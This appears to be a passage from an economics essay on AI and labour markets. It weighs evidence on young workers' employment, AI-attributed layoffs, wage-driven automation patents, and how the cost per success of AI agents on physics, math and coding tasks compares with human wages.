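Employers created this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

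How people use AI seems to matter too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to estimate how often AI does a task in a person's place and how often it helps a person do it. Employment among young workers fell in occupations where AI mostly replaces people's work, while employment held steady or grew, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where AI mostly helps.

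After inflation, base pay has followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations, at every age. These averages can mislead, because if a firm stops hiring juniors, its average pay rises even when nobody gets a raise, since better-paid seniors make up more of its staff. The researchers therefore also looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment and was not limited to young workers. For young new hires, starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure.

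The result for new hires is especially informative because employers can offer a newcomer less without breaking any agreement, while cutting the pay of existing staff is hard. If young people had been bidding against AI, like the bookkeeper in the opening example, starting pay in exposed jobs should have dropped. But base pay excludes bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which make up much of the income in some of the most exposed occupations. The sample also excludes freelancers, who quote a new price for every job and could cut their rates much faster.

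Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that pay may be flat either because wages are sticky in the short run or because AI raises pay in some jobs and lowers it in others. Pay can rise when AI takes over the easy parts of a job, because the people who still do it need more expertise and can charge more for it, but pay falls when AI takes over the expert parts, because more people can then do the job.

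Pay could also have stayed flat even if wages weren't sticky, because young people who can't get an exposed job can take a different one. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the lost jobs, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. As long as those other jobs pay about as well, nobody has to accept a low offer in an exposed one, just as the $22 warehouse job kept the bookkeeper from bidding any lower. The wage argument itself therefore predicts fairly stable pay while machines can do only some jobs. Three and a half years of flat pay make it more plausible that machines could undercut people for a while, but they are weak evidence of how long people would hold out for the old wage if they had no other occupation.

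It is also uncertain how much of the employment gap AI caused. Among young workers, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen about 18 percentage points behind employment in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation shrinks the gap to about 9 points, but this may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at much of what colleges teach. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, and some of the later decline reversed that boom. Rising interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap.

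A more serious problem is that ADP's records show a much larger gap than national data do. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed occupations fell about 13 points behind the least exposed in the ADP sample, but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the national shortfall is probably well below 19%.

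### Layoffs and hiring in late 2026

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with well over a hundred million jobs. The count excludes jobs lost when firms freeze hiring or don't replace people who leave, and the ADP records suggest that most of the adjustment happens that way. Goldman used a model to estimate the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June.

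Companies may also blame AI for layoffs it did not cause. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, said in April that money for jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. In the firm's figures, employers attributed a record 38,579 cuts to AI in May and only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable over that time, so the figures probably depend a good deal on how companies choose to explain the cuts.

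American employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. AI was also creating work. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. Those jobs end when the buildings are complete, but for now they raise demand for workers who do what machines can't, which makes AI's effect on total employment hard to see.

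Goldman expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). One reason may be that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, a finding that *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes to Goldman economist Joseph Briggs.

If Briggs is right, some firms already employ people whom a machine could replace for less, and will keep them until the next recession. The fact that a person still has a job is then poor evidence that no machine is cheaper. Much the same is true in Fornino and Manera's model, where firms keep workers to absorb shocks. Because the surveys of AI researchers are about feasibility, the strict clause could come true years before a wave of layoffs made it visible.

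### Whether higher pay leads to more automation

According to the wage argument, cheap labour keeps existing machines out of use. It might also discourage engineers from inventing new ones, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's long-run model. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) tested this with patent data in *Induced Automation Innovation*.

To identify automation patents, they searched the text of European patents for terms such as "robot" and "numerical control", found the categories of machinery in which those terms were common, and included every patent in those categories. Their sample of 3,236 firms accounted for just over half of the world's automation inventions in machinery between 1997 and 2011.

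A robot maker's incentives depend on what its customers pay their workers, and many of those customers are abroad. The researchers therefore averaged wages across 41 countries for each firm, giving more weight to countries where the firm had filed more of its earlier patents. Suppose two German robot makers differ only in their main market, which is France for one and the United States for the other. If low-skill pay rises in France, the firm that sells there has more reason to develop robots. Comparing the two firms removes the effect of anything that affects all German firms in the same year.

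Firms filed 2–5% more automation patents about two years after the wages their customers paid low-skilled workers rose by 1%. Their filings for other machinery patents did not change. If growing markets had encouraged all kinds of invention, those filings should have increased too.

Hémous and colleagues also found that higher minimum wages led to more automation patents. Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 increased the supply of labour and lowered its cost, particularly for low-skilled work. Foreign firms that depended more on the German market then produced fewer automation inventions than those that depended on it less. The German case is more relevant to the milestone because it shows inventors responding to cheaper labour.

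Other studies have looked at how wages affect jobs and the use of existing machines. Hémous and colleagues cite Lordan and Neumark (2018), who found that higher minimum wages displace workers in automatable jobs, and Fan, Hu and Tang (2021), who found that higher minimum wages lead Chinese firms to adopt industrial robots. The effect on adoption ends once every firm has the machine, but an effect on invention can last longer because later inventors build on earlier work.

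If the estimates apply equally to pay cuts, a 10% fall in low-skill wages would reduce automation patents by between 19% and 41%. Falling pay would then delay the milestone both by lowering the cost that machines must fall below and by slowing the research that makes them cheaper. Suppose the care machine's cost takes two years to halve instead of one once carers' pay starts to fall in year 5. If the lowest possible wage is $5 an hour, the machine first costs less than that in year 9 instead of year 7. Lower pay could also delay the capability milestone if engineers had not yet worked out how to automate some tasks.

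These results may apply only partly to AI, because they concern factory machinery and low-skilled workers. Higher pay for high-skilled workers *reduced* automation patents by a similar amount, probably because firms need skilled people to work with the machines. AI competes with many of those skilled people, so their pay could affect its development differently. The researchers want more work on this question, according to AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*. AI companies also sell the same model to customers in many occupations, so a pay cut in one occupation would probably have little effect on how much the companies invest.

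### What AI work costs beside human work

On some tasks, AI is already far cheaper than people. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, models that can use tools such as web search and programming, on 50 unpublished problems collected from theoretical physicists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 98% correctly at an average cost of less than $3 a problem. Without AI, a world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less.

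If the expert costs $60 an hour and takes eight hours, her answer costs $480, or 160 times as much as the machine's. She would have to work for about 38 cents an hour to match the machine. For this kind of calculation, machines are strictly cheaper at today's wages and would remain so after almost any fall in pay.

The physicists had already worked out the answers, so checking the machine's work cost almost nothing. With a new problem, somebody would have to check the result. If that took half an hour at $60 an hour, it would cost $30, ten times the price of the calculation, but the machine would still be much cheaper overall. The hourly wage at which the expert could match the machine's cost would rise only from 38 to 40 cents, because a fall in pay would make checking cheaper too.

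Chandra and colleagues say the problems involve applying known techniques to get a new result. Physicists also have to decide which questions are worth asking and turn them into calculations, and Chandra and colleagues think this still requires human experts.

*FrontierPhysics* tests agents on physics research from beginning to end. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a run with GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting cost $26.91 on average. Half of the runs cost less than $15.24, but one in twenty cost more than about $90. Smaller models cost much less, in one case an average of 41 cents. These are prices per attempt, and an attempt can fail. What an employer ultimately pays for is a success:

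cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

Failed attempts can account for most of what an AI success costs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt each at 68 mathematical conjectures, with a limit of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two and reached the limit on the other 66. If each failure cost $300, each success cost about $10,000, including failures. At $60 an hour, that would pay for about four weeks of a mathematician's time. The other four models resolved none, so their cost per success is undefined.

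In 2026, the software company GitHub used AI agents to rewrite the program that runs its coding assistant, Copilot, in another programming language. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines said one engineer had produced the more than 800,000 lines of new code using $120,000 in tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge.

Suppose that without AI the job would have taken five people a year, or 10,000 hours, at $100 an hour including overheads. That labour would have cost $1 million, more than eight times the AI bill. But people also worked on the AI-assisted rewrite. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes about 14.5 weeks of work, with human review and 128 separate sets of changes.

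| Cost of the rewrite with AI | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI | reported | $120,000 |
| Lead engineer | 580 hours at $100 | $58,000 |
| Review | 16 hours for each set of changes, at $100 | $204,800 |
| Total | | $382,800 |

On these assumptions, reviewing the code cost more than writing it, but the whole project still cost less than half what it would have with people alone. The surveys ask about "unaided" machines, so the rewrite would not count towards their milestone. The rewrite also probably replaced few jobs. Toub (2026) wrote in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, on GitHub's blog, that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents", so without AI the company would probably have kept the old program.

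### Costs of longer tasks

If AI becomes more expensive relative to people as tasks get longer, the delay between a capability milestone and a cost-based one could grow. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

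In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* used a METR chart to estimate what AI models cost per hour of human work. At their cheapest, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. The models' cost rose sharply as they approached the limits of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks. Ord concluded that when AI first became able to do long tasks, it would be too expensive to be practical.

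Those figures are probably too high. Ord pointed out that METR seemed to have estimated the cost of OpenAI's newer models from the prices of an older one. His method also probably overstates hourly costs, because a model reaches a two-hour horizon partly by succeeding at some much longer tasks. The budget has to cover those tasks too, but Ord divided it by only two hours.

The more recent physics results are also more favourable to AI than Ord expected. GPT-6 Astra's calculations cost about 38 cents for each hour an expert would have needed, assuming eight hours per calculation, which matches the lowest rate on Ord's chart. Physics calculations differ from software projects, but AI can clearly do at least some day-long tasks very cheaply.

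Even if each attempt costs the same per hour of work, long tasks can still be expensive because they fail more often. Suppose an agent has a four-hour horizon and is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task. Its chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is then 0.5^(*t*/4), so it needs 2^(*t*/4) attempts on average. If each attempt costs $15 per hour of human work,

cost per success = $15 × *t* × 2^(*t*/4).

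A person who earns *w* dollars an hour costs *w* × *t*, so the agent is cheaper when

*t* < 4 × log₂(*w*/15).

When human workers earn $120 an hour, the agent is cheaper for tasks of up to 12 hours, although it succeeds at a 12-hour task only once in eight attempts. The table shows the results for lower wages, and for when someone earning the same wage must spend an hour checking each attempt.

| Pay per hour | Longest task the agent does as cheaply, without checking | With an hour of checking per attempt |
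|---|---|---|
| $120 | 12 hours | 8 hours |
| $60 | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| $30 | 4 hours | none |
| $15 | none | none |

Each time pay halves, the shortest task on which people can match the agent becomes four hours shorter, even though the agent is no less capable. Better agents raise that minimum length. If the agent's horizon doubled to eight hours, people earning $120 an hour could match it only on tasks of at least 24 hours. To match it on a 12-hour task, they would have to accept about $42 an hour.

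The calculation also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. But an agent that fails at a task may keep failing for the same reason, however many times someone pays to run it again. In that case, it has not reached the capability milestone for that task.

### The wage at which people could match machines

All these comparisons use today's wages, which depend on the work people can still do and machines can't. A physicist may earn $60 an hour partly because she knows which calculations are worth doing. If AI could judge that too, her pay might change, and a ratio based on $60 would no longer apply. The wage at which she would cost the same as AI for the same work is more useful to a forecaster, because it doesn't depend on what she earns now. That wage still depends on the price of compute, which could rise if companies wanted AI for every kind of work.

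That wage varies widely between tasks. For the physics calculations it is about 38 cents an hour, or 40 cents with checking. For the GitHub rewrite, on the assumptions above, people working without AI would have needed 10,000 hours, while the AI project needed $120,000 and 2,628 hours of human work. The two cost the same when

10,000 × *w* = $120,000 + 2,628 × *w*,

which gives a wage of about $16 an hour, including overheads. If employers could hire people for as little as $5 an hour, pay could fall far enough for people to match AI on the rewrite, though not on the physics. One such task would be enough to keep the strict clause false.

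The most expensive tasks for machines are the least likely to appear in these studies. Nobody can calculate a cost per success until a machine succeeds, and the studies cover only work on a computer. They contain no price for an hour of machine care, the task that determines whether the clause is true in the running example.
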